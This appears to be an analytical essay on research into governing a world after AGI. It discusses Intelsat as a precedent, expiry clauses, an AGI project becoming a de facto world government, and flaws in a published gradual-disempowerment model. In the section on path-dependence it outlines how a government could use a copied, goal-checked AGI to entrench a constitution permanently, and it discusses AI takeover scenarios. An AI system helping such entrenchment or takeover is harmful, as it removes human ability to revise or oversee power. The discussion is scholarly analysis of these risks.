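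In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to work with other countries on a satellite system. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that founded Intelsat. It launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

Votes depended on how much each country was likely to use the system, judged by its international telephone traffic. This gave the Americans about 60 per cent of the votes. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed a further 12.5 per cent, which meant winning some European votes. If members still disagreed about a budget, contract or launch after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it. In practice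 the members made most decisions unanimously.

Other researchers can check these claims against the treaties, and sometimes with simple arithmetic. The study gives the starting American share as 60.1 per cent and says it could never fall below 50.5, because countries that joined later could receive at most 17 per cent between them. But 60.1 × 0.83 is 49.9, so the Americans would have lost their majority. A starting share of 61.0 gives 50.6, so 60.1 is probably a typo for 61.0.

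The Americans got these terms by promising to renegotiate them. They were in a hurry because they wanted a success in the space race and feared that the telephone company AT&T would build its own network mainly for rich countries. Everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the Europeans accepted a weak position at first in return for a stronger one later. Talks began in 1969, and the definitive agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent, transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself, and allowed regional systems.

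The United States could have built a satellite system alone, but it chose to share control because it expected to gain more that way. This case shows that such plans can work, but not how often, and the Baruch Plan failed. AGI would also matter much more to armed forces than satellites did. Companies own most of the chips for training AI, whereas the US government controlled all the American rockets in the 1960s. However, the United States now depends on ASML in the Netherlands and the chip manufacturer TSMC in Taiwan, which gives its allies more bargaining power than they had over satellites.

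Hadshar and MacAskill did not argue that an international AGI project would be good. They also left open who should belong to one, how to weight the votes, how to share the benefits, and how to enforce the rules against a member with a decisive lead. Those are most of the details Dafoe asked for in 2018.

### Institutions that expire

In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, MacAskill generalised from the case and recommended that any major new institution for governing superintelligence include a reauthorisation clause, which requires members to approve the institution again after a set period.

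If the institution lapses without that approval, the clause is stricter than Intelsat's arrangement. Intelsat's members had to negotiate new terms, but the old ones stayed in force until they finished, more than eight years after signing. The American negotiators tried to make the interim period as long as possible. Keeping old terms in force during a deadlock lets the members who benefit from them hold out. Letting the institution expire instead gives the advantage to the members who could manage best without it, which in an AGI project would probably be whoever held the chips and the models.

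An ally with 10 per cent of the votes that expects to win 25 per cent at the renegotiation has good reason to sign a temporary agreement. If it expects the leader to pull further ahead, leaving it with only 2 per cent later, it should insist on permanent terms now. Forethought noted that the United States would also be less willing to trade later influence for early control if its lead in AI were growing. Expiry clauses are therefore most attractive to both sides when everyone expects the leader's advantage to shrink, which is what made them work for Intelsat.

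Temporary control can also have permanent effects. American officials were willing to lose influence over Intelsat later because they cared most about the early decisions, especially which satellites to use. They got the geostationary satellites they wanted, which stay above the same place on Earth and work with simple ground stations that poor countries could afford. In an AGI project, the early decisions would include which goals and rules to build into the system. Members might not be able to undo those decisions when the agreement ran out.

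Researchers can study how expiry clauses have worked in national law. Congress put an end date on parts of the Patriot Act of 2001, then renewed them repeatedly until three provisions lapsed in 2020. A larger collection of such cases could show how often a renewal involves a real review, which designers of AI institutions would want to know.

### If the first AGI project became a world government

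In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Hadshar started from a possible future and asked what it would imply. The future they chose comes about in four steps:

1. The first project to build AGI has to decide whose rules the system will follow, and by default its governing board has the final say.
2. AGI speeds up AI research so much that the project soon has superintelligence.
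3. This puts the project so far ahead that it could disarm other powers or stop them from building their own.
4. The board then decides what happens to the world, which makes it a world government in practice.

They did not claim that this will happen. That depends on how fast and for how long AI improves, and on whether the project needs outsiders along the way. Other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until they got access to the system.

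If the scenario is possible, they argued, several features of the project become more desirable. Governments should lead it, because companies have no experience of governing political power. Several democracies should share control, so that the others can resist if one turns authoritarian. The arrangement should be temporary, and each country's votes should be fixed and weighted. Outsiders should receive large benefits and credible promises that the project will respect their sovereignty.

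Their case for a coalition of democracies over a global democracy relies partly on how many more people each step would represent. Going from one ruler to an electorate of 100 million increases the number represented 100 million times, while going from several hundred million to all 8 billion increases it only about ten times. They also cited a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be good, compared with 31 per cent in the coalition's likely members. The number of people represented is a reasonable measure of protection against a dictator but a less convincing measure of fairness, because going from no vote to one is a significant gain for the billions left out.

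Fixing each country's share of votes is meant to stop a country from taking over by creating more digital citizens. But fixed shares become outdated as populations change. If countries with 300 million and 100 million people receive votes in a three-to-one ratio, and the smaller country then grows to 3 billion, each citizen of the first country will have 30 times as much voting power as each citizen of the second. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledged this tension but did not resolve it.

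It is easy to read more into their conclusions than they intended. Let *p* be the probability of the scenario, *W* the value of some feature if it happens, and *N* the feature's value if it does not. The feature is worth having overall if

*pW* + (1 − *p*)*N* > 0

MacAskill and Hadshar argued only that *W* is greater than *N*. Suppose that sharing the project among several governments has a value of 10 in the scenario but −2 otherwise, because it slows everyone down. Sharing is then a good idea only if *p* is above one sixth. Two readers could accept every argument in the note and still disagree about whether to share the project, because one thinks the scenario is more likely than the other does.

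Like the twelve desiderata, the note indicates which direction to go in but not how far, and readers can examine each step from premise to conclusion. It also makes the question manageable by assuming answers to the hardest unknowns about the world after AGI. Rival answers are harder to tell apart, because nobody has observed such a project and the values of *W* and *N* remain matters of judgement.

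The note came from a line of research that its author did not plan to continue. But the same series includes Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, which draws heavily on Intelsat and offers a draft treaty. MacAskill was not confident in all of its suggestions but thought concrete ones would be easier to criticise. Narrow studies can thus contribute to a design, though drafting a treaty brings back many of the difficulties that narrowing avoided.

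### Selling shares in AGI

Bostrom took part of the same problem in another direction. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, considers leaving AGI development to one or more companies, under these conditions:

- people around the world can own shares
- governments are less likely to seize the companies
- corporate governance is stronger than usual
- the government sets a framework for responsible development
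- countries add international agreements as far as these are desirable and feasible.

He called the model very imperfect but argued that it has advantages over the Manhattan Project, CERN and Intelsat models in inclusiveness, incentives and practicality, particularly if AGI arrives soon. Sen recommended this kind of comparison.

Economists can gather evidence on parts of the comparison, such as who buys shares in AI companies and how often governments have expropriated foreign investors. But shares spread wealth more easily than control, as the founders' special share at Anthropic shows. The girl in Azerbaijan from Bostrom's earlier paper may also have no savings to invest.

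### When a published model fails a check

A narrowed question can still get an unreliable answer, even after peer review. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026), presented at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICLR, is about how people might lose control of government without anyone seizing it. "Policy myopia" is the habit of attending to visible crises instead of slow, hidden risks. Sahoo argues that AI systems would strengthen this habit, and that officials would hand more decisions to the systems to keep up and eventually lose the skill to question their recommendations.

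In the model, *C* is the human capacity to make and contest decisions, and *D* is the share of decisions left to AI. Each year

*C*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *C*<sub>*t*</sub> × (1 − *δD*<sub>*t*</sub> − *α*·*u*<sub>*t*</sub>)

where *u* is 1 if people leave their capacity unused that year and 0 if they use it. Sahoo sets *δ* at 0.08 and *α* at 0.09. The paper reports that capacity reaches a point of no return after 18 years, give or take 3, and that a full redesign of institutions would allow it to recover.

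The equation can't produce that recovery. The expression in brackets is never more than 1, so capacity can never rise. Irreversible decline is therefore an assumption of Sahoo's model, not a finding.

The figure of 18 years is no more certain. Sahoo doesn't specify the function that determines delegation, except that it rises when public outrage rises and when human capacity falls. Its exact form matters because if AI makes every decision from the start and people stop using their skills, about 3 per cent of their capacity (0.83¹⁸) is left after 18 years, compared with 48 per cent (0.96¹⁸) if AI makes half the decisions and people keep practising.

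The margin of three years also looks too small. The model contains no chance events, so each set of inputs gives a single date, and a margin has to come from varying the inputs. Sahoo considers values of *δ* from 0.03 to 0.15 and of *α* from 0.02 to 0.15. Across these values, the time to fall to that 3 per cent under full delegation and disuse would range from about 9 years to about 65.

Some of the sources for these values don't seem to fit either. One source for the rate at which people lose skills is a psychology article called *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. Sahoo also supports a loss of 8 per cent a year by citing losses of 10 to 15 per cent a month among people who rely on AI, but a loss of 10 per cent every month comes to 72 per cent after a year.

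Sahoo's concern may still be justified, since people do lose skills they don't practise. The most researchable part of the paper is a list of signs to watch for, such as how often officials challenge an AI system's recommendations and how long experts stay in prevention jobs. A ministry that uses AI to assess benefit claims could start counting such challenges now. The ministry could also slip in some recommendations known to be wrong and see how many the officials caught, to find out whether they were losing their judgement or the system was making fewer mistakes.

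## Good judgement or a blind spot

A historian could have drawn lessons for AI from Intelsat in 2018, when Dafoe published his agenda. Governments had signed Intelsat's interim agreements in 1964, and studying them didn't require AGI or even a good language model. The few people who worked on AI governance in 2018 mostly chose other subjects. Whether they chose well depends on their research taste, meaning their judgement about which questions were worth working on at the time.

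Good taste in research involves judging whether a question is important and whether anyone knows how to start on it. When a reader asked Fin Moorhouse of Forethought what he appreciated in his colleagues, in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* of April 2026, he mentioned telling important questions apart from those that are "just conceptually interesting but not urgent". The mathematician Richard Hamming also wanted a plan of attack. Physicists are right to leave time travel alone, even though it would change everything, because nobody knows how to begin.

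Neglecting a question is a blind spot only if the question mattered, useful work on it was possible, and people had poor reasons for avoiding it. Good reasons can turn out to be wrong through bad luck, so the reasons have to be judged by what people could have known between about 2018 and 2022.

A defender of the field's judgement could give three reasons for leaving ideal governance alone:

1. Effort goes furthest on questions that can produce results.
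2. Survival and safety come first, since an extinct species has no use for a constitution.
3. People closer to AGI will know more, perhaps with help from AI, and can decide then.

### How much tractability varies

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) offers an argument against giving up on hard problems too quickly. It assumes logarithmic returns, meaning each doubling of resources solves the same share of a problem.

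| Share solved by each doubling | Resources needed to solve 10% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.07 times the present amount |
| 10% | 2 times |
| 1% | about 1,000 times |

Large, neglected problems as easy as those in the top row must be rare, since one doubling would solve them. Forethought therefore expects most problems that seem at all tractable to differ in tractability by no more than a factor of about 100. Importance and neglectedness vary more, so a funder shouldn't dismiss an important, neglected problem just because it looks hard.

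The argument is weaker for a question that nobody has a method for answering. Ten researchers might get nowhere for years until somebody invents a way to compare the answers, and then progress might be quick. Forethought also makes an exception for problems without a plan of attack, but says the areas it recommends, such as AI rights and space governance, do have one. That is plausible for many narrow questions, but designers still have no good way to rank complete constitutions for a world with AGI.

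A funder who doesn't know whether a question is tractable can pay for a trial. Suppose a research programme costs 20 units and has a 10 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Funding it outright loses 10 units on average. Now suppose that a trial costing 1 unit shows whether the programme would work. The funder pays for the rest only if it would, and expects to gain

0.1 × (100 − 20) − 1 = 7

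But a year of work on post-AGI constitutions might produce a clever paper whose quality nobody can judge. If the trial also passes half of the programmes that would fail, the funder wastes another 0.9 × 0.5 × 20 = 9 units on average, and the gain of 7 becomes a loss of 2. So the first reason is a strong objection to work whose failure nobody would notice, but a much weaker one to a study like the one of Intelsat, where a reader can find a mistake by checking the arithmetic.

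### Survival first

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays, disputed the idea that survival should get nearly all the attention. Let *S* be the chance that humanity gets through this century without a catastrophe that leaves the future almost worthless. Let *F* be the expected value of the future if it does, as a share of the best that is feasible. The expected value of the future is then

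*V* = *S* × *F*

In MacAskill's example, *S* is 80 per cent and *F* is 10 per cent, so *V* is 8 per cent. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise *V* to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 points. Raising *F* to 100 per cent would raise *V* to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. In this model, improving the future offers a larger potential gain than securing it whenever *S* is greater than *F*. Someone who puts *S* at 30 per cent and *F* at 60 per cent should therefore give priority to survival.

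The worlds that need saving may also be worse than average. In an example from *The Basic Case*, the world is equally likely to be well run, with *F* at 19 per cent and a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with *F* at 1 per cent and a 38 per cent risk. If someone prevents a catastrophe, the chance that their world is badly run is 38 ÷ (38 + 2), or 95 per cent. The future they saved has an expected value of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 19 = 1.9 per cent of the best feasible, instead of the 10 per cent they might have assumed.

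These calculations estimate how much there is to gain, but they don't show that anyone can gain it. MacAskill called tractability the strongest argument against his view and was not confident that improving the future deserves priority over survival. *F* also covers far more than institutions, including the character of AI systems and the moral views of the people who control them. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objected that the future could be worse than nothing, for instance if people mistreat digital minds on a huge scale. In that case, the kind of future people survive into would matter even more, though the paper also doubted that anyone can predict how to improve it.

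A reader of Forethought's newsletter argued that if the risk of catastrophe is especially high in the next few years, people should reduce it first and improve the future afterwards. MacAskill agreed, but only if other people will take up the less urgent work later. If they won't, somebody who cares about the work has to start early.

"Survival first" is a better defence of how the field divided its money than of the near absence of people working on ideals. Muehlhauser had trouble finding enough good grants in those years, so a modest grant for work on ideals wouldn't necessarily have taken money from safety. A political theorist who understands federalism also can't easily switch to testing neural networks. The argument justifies giving most resources to survival, but it doesn't justify stopping at five notes out of 796.

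### Leaving it to people who will know more

Deferral means leaving a question to people who will know more later, possibly with help from AI. The case for it is that people today only need to make superintelligence safe. If superintelligence has goals of its own and takes over, nobody will use a human constitution, and if it does what people intend, they can ask it to design one.

MacAskill and Moorhouse examined this argument in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up research, including research on AI, so much that a century of progress might take a decade. They accepted the argument for some problems. If AI will soon find new drugs far faster than people can, searching for drug candidates by hand today has limited value. They applied similar reasoning to nanotechnology, which they expected to come late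 in the explosion, but they still wanted a few people to learn about it. Other problems can't wait, for various reasons.

| Problem | Why waiting could be costly |
|---|---|
| A group uses AI to seize a country | It could succeed before AI is good enough to help prevent it, and would then control the later systems |
| Rules for autonomous weapons | States are setting the norms now |
| Claims to resources in space | New agreements may come by about 2027, and the last major one lasted nearly 60 years |
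| Who runs governments and AI companies | Terms of office last years, and replacing people takes months |
| Agreements between rivals to share power | The winner has no reason to share once the contest is over |

Putting off research on ideal governance makes sense if the people who decide later will be better placed to do so, if the decisions will still be open then, and if later research would not build on early work.

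#### Will later deciders be better placed?

People who design governance later will have seen more of how AI develops. A designer in 2018 could only have guessed who would build the leading systems and what they would need to do it. One who waited until 2026 learned that several companies, rather than a government laboratory, were building them, and that the companies needed enormous data centres.

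It is less clear whether AI will also improve their judgement. In the thread with Moorhouse, participants discussed when the world should pause AI development to work on philosophical and strategic problems. One thought a pause might be ten times as useful once AI could help with the work. Another replied that AI might stay relatively bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, because developers train it with huge amounts of data and quick feedback, which these subjects lack. AI might even slow progress in them by producing convincing arguments for false conclusions. The first answered that AI systems had been fairly good at philosophy so far, and that philosophy needs only thinking, whereas much of science has to wait for experiments.

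The worry about feedback seems sound for constitutions. A mathematician can check an AI system's proof, but a government finds an AI-designed constitution as hard to judge as a human-designed one. AI could still find loopholes and contradictions that people miss, so later designers would probably have better drafts to choose from, though they might have no better way to choose between them.

Later deciders may also be less impartial. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagined the United States and China agreeing that whoever wins the race to superintelligence will share power with the other. Suppose each values power by the square root of its share, and one has an 80 per cent chance of winning everything. The favourite would value a guaranteed 80 per cent share at √0.8, or about 0.89, and the gamble at 0.8. The other side would value a guaranteed 20 per cent share at about 0.45 and the gamble at 0.2,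 so both should sign before the race ends. If the favourite then won, sharing power would reduce the value of its outcome from 1 to about 0.89. The loser would still need a way to enforce the promise, which MacAskill and Moorhouse admitted is very challenging.

#### Will the decisions still be open?

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argued that some choices made this century could last almost indefinitely. He described how a dominant government could make a constitution permanent:

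1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal.
2. It gives that AGI control of the country, or builds every military and police system to obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that nobody can easily destroy it.
4. It reloads the original from time to time to check that later versions have kept the same goals.

The last step is like bringing James Madison back to settle disputes about the US Constitution. A government would not need such a system from the start. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) suggests that short periods of entrenchment can turn into longer ones. A regime able to hold power for ten years might use that time to develop the means to hold it for fifty.

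The evidence for this kind of lock-in is necessarily thin, because it has never happened. Karnofsky's argument that this could be the most important century rests partly on it, but in *Weak point in "most important century"* he called his own main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". The critic of *Better Futures* accepted that early choices might last but saw no evidence that anyone can predict whether their effects will be good. For example, a space treaty signed now might be worse than one written later with the help of superintelligence.

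To defer one question responsibly, people have to answer several others about institutions. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggested an agreement that nobody may send probes to settle space beyond the solar system, at least temporarily or without wide approval. This would postpone the decision about how to divide the galaxy until people can get better advice, but the agreement's designers would still have to work out who can lift the ban, how to detect a launch, and what happens if a member leaves.

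Some smaller decisions are already partly closed. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, chose their structures before research on similar companies could inform them.

#### Does early work accumulate?

Suppose ten people study a question from 2020 to 2030, and AI then supplies the equivalent of 5,000 researchers. The AI could repeat those 100 person-years of work in about a week. If nobody needs the answer for another year, the early research saved very little.

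The case for leaving work to future AI seems weaker when the work produces something other than an answer. AI can't give an official ten years of experience in a week, and it may not be able to speed up negotiations between governments that distrust one another. Early work can also make useful AI available sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommended collecting data, formulating precise questions, and helping civil servants who handle sensitive matters get access to the best systems. Gaining even a few months could matter when everything else is moving so quickly.

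They also gave an example of constitutional work that AI developers need now. Developers write specifications for how their systems should behave. If a system must obey both the US Constitution and the president, its developer has to decide what it should do when an order may be unconstitutional, and how sure it must be before it refuses. The developer can't leave this to a later superintelligence, because the system may receive such an order first. Lawyers can already draw on cases and theories about unlawful orders.

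Deferral is a good reason not to write the voting rules for 2060, but a poor reason to ignore who will control the first very capable systems or how to keep later choices open. MacAskill and Moorhouse benefited from writing in 2025, but most of these distinctions did not depend on recent events. For example, Dafoe had already pointed out in 2018 that people would bargain more fairly before they knew who would win.

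### Looking where it is easy to look

One could argue that the neglect is a blind spot because a lot may depend on early choices. On this view, researchers study what they can publish, and the neglect then perpetuates itself.

A doctoral student has to write something that examiners can assess, and a think tank has to show its funders that officials used its reports. Both have reason to study chip exports rather than the constitution of a society with digital minds. People often criticize this as choosing questions because they are easier to study, even if the answers that matter most lie elsewhere.

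It can be good judgement to search under the lamp first, even when the key is probably elsewhere, but continuing there after repeated failures would be a blind spot. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the key is under the lamp and an 80 per cent chance that it is in the dark. If the key is in the place searched, a search finds it half the time under the lamp but only one time in 20 in the dark. The first search therefore has a 10 per cent chance of success under the lamp, against 4 per cent in the dark. After two failed searches under the lamp, the chance that the key is there drops to about 6 per cent. A third search there would succeed only 2.9 per cent of the time, against 4.7 per cent in the dark, so the next search should be in the dark.

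Unlike the person who searches for a lost key under a lamp because the light is better there, AI governance researchers found useful things where they looked, such as the bottlenecks in chip supply, so they had a reason to stay. Pressure to publish also explains less in this field than it might in a university department, since funders let early grantees follow their interests and valued some very speculative work. Nobody has measured how many researchers avoided ideal governance because they couldn't publish on it, and the number could be very small.

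### A question without researchers

Neglect can sustain itself even if nobody is biased. A question that nobody studies acquires no methods, data or experienced supervisors. Newcomers looking for a promising subject see this and choose another, so the question remains unstudied.

When Forethought launched in 2025, a reader asked whether the organisation would work on plans to avoid gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence to AI without anyone seizing power. A member of the team said yes, but was less convinced of the work's value. The team member thought that people would probably see the worst versions coming and stop them, that the likelier versions might be strange rather than bad, and that steering history away from the bad ones seemed particularly hard. The reader replied that seeing a social dilemma coming is not enough to stop it, because each party still gains by doing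 what harms everyone. The reader thought the problem might need a lot of work to become tractable, but was important enough to deserve it.

They could both be right about how hard the problem was at the time. They disagreed about how much easier it would get if people worked on it, and neither could show that their answer was right. The models that MacInnes and Patell presented a few months later mildly support the reader's view, because they turned a vague worry into conditions that others can examine. But Sahoo's model shows that researchers can also add equations without learning much.

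MacAskill's main example of a problem becoming easier is AI safety, which he said had looked "incredibly intractable" a decade earlier until concerted effort made it tractable. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked, "Has it really?" and doubted that anyone is safer now. This objection conflates better methods with greater safety, since a field can gain good methods while the danger grows faster. Safety researchers can certainly do experiments now that they couldn't do in 2015, but this is partly because companies built language models to experiment on, which would have happened without the researchers. The example therefore supports waiting almost as well as it supports effort, except that a field with trained people could start using the new models at once.

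The time this research takes is another reason not to have waited. *The Basic Case* warns that work on neglected areas may not pay off soon enough, since AI safety and AI governance took many years to develop, and that such work looks better if AGI is at least three years away. People who began in 2018, when Dafoe was asking for recruits, would have had eight years by now. The objection is much stronger against starting in 2025 than it was against starting in 2018.

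### The revival since 2025

Research on the subject picked up again in 2025 with Forethought's launch, *Better Futures*, Bostrom's paper on shareholding and the first workshop on post-AGI equilibria, though its aim was not quite the master plan. MacAskill thinks people should act as if they have almost no idea what the best feasible future looks like. He aims instead for what he calls viatopia, a state from which society can find its way to a very good future. In that state, the risk of catastrophe is low, people hold many moral views and many options remain open. A reader in Moorhouse's thread went further and proposed improving society step by step without aiming at a distant target. Moorhouse hoped the two approaches would mostly recommend the same things, such as preventing any small group from taking all the power.

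Large gaps remain in the research. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice, that he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. The critic of *Better Futures* thought some of its proposed research questions "seem essentially impossible", including how likely a future society is to get most things right but make one crucial moral mistake. Nobody has gone back to the hardest questions and made them tractable.

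The revival fits the view that useful work was always possible. The Intelsat treaties were old, Patell's branch of game theory dates from the 1970s, and MacAskill has said that *Better Futures* took about eight years, so he must have started around 2017. Two rich donors paid for Forethought's first years, which suggests that new funding mattered as well as new methods.

Eight years of preparation could mean that the work was possible in 2017, but it also fits the view that waiting helped because the work could not be finished until much later. The case for Intelsat as a precedent depends on AGI being mainly commercial, which was easier to foresee in 2025 than in 2018. The donors may also have become interested only because AGI seemed closer.

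Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by removing from each recent study every fact that nobody could have known in 2018. If the main conclusion still holds, the work was possible then. If it depends on how companies built language models, or on experiments with those models, waiting was necessary. Researchers would need to be careful, because a question can look obvious once someone else has asked it.

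The records of funders and institutes would give better evidence of people's reasons. If Open Philanthropy or GovAI turned down detailed, checkable proposals on post-AGI institutions, that would suggest a blind spot. If several able people tried such work and abandoned it after a year without producing results, the others were probably right to stay away. Judges could compare the abandoned drafts with recent papers without knowing when each was written.

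A funder could also test whether it makes sense to wait by listing twenty narrow questions about governance after AGI, choosing ten at random to fund now, and leaving the rest until 2029. If the later researchers, with the help of AI, get as far in a month as the earlier ones did in years, the early start was worth very little, unless somebody had to make a decision in the meantime that depended on the answers.
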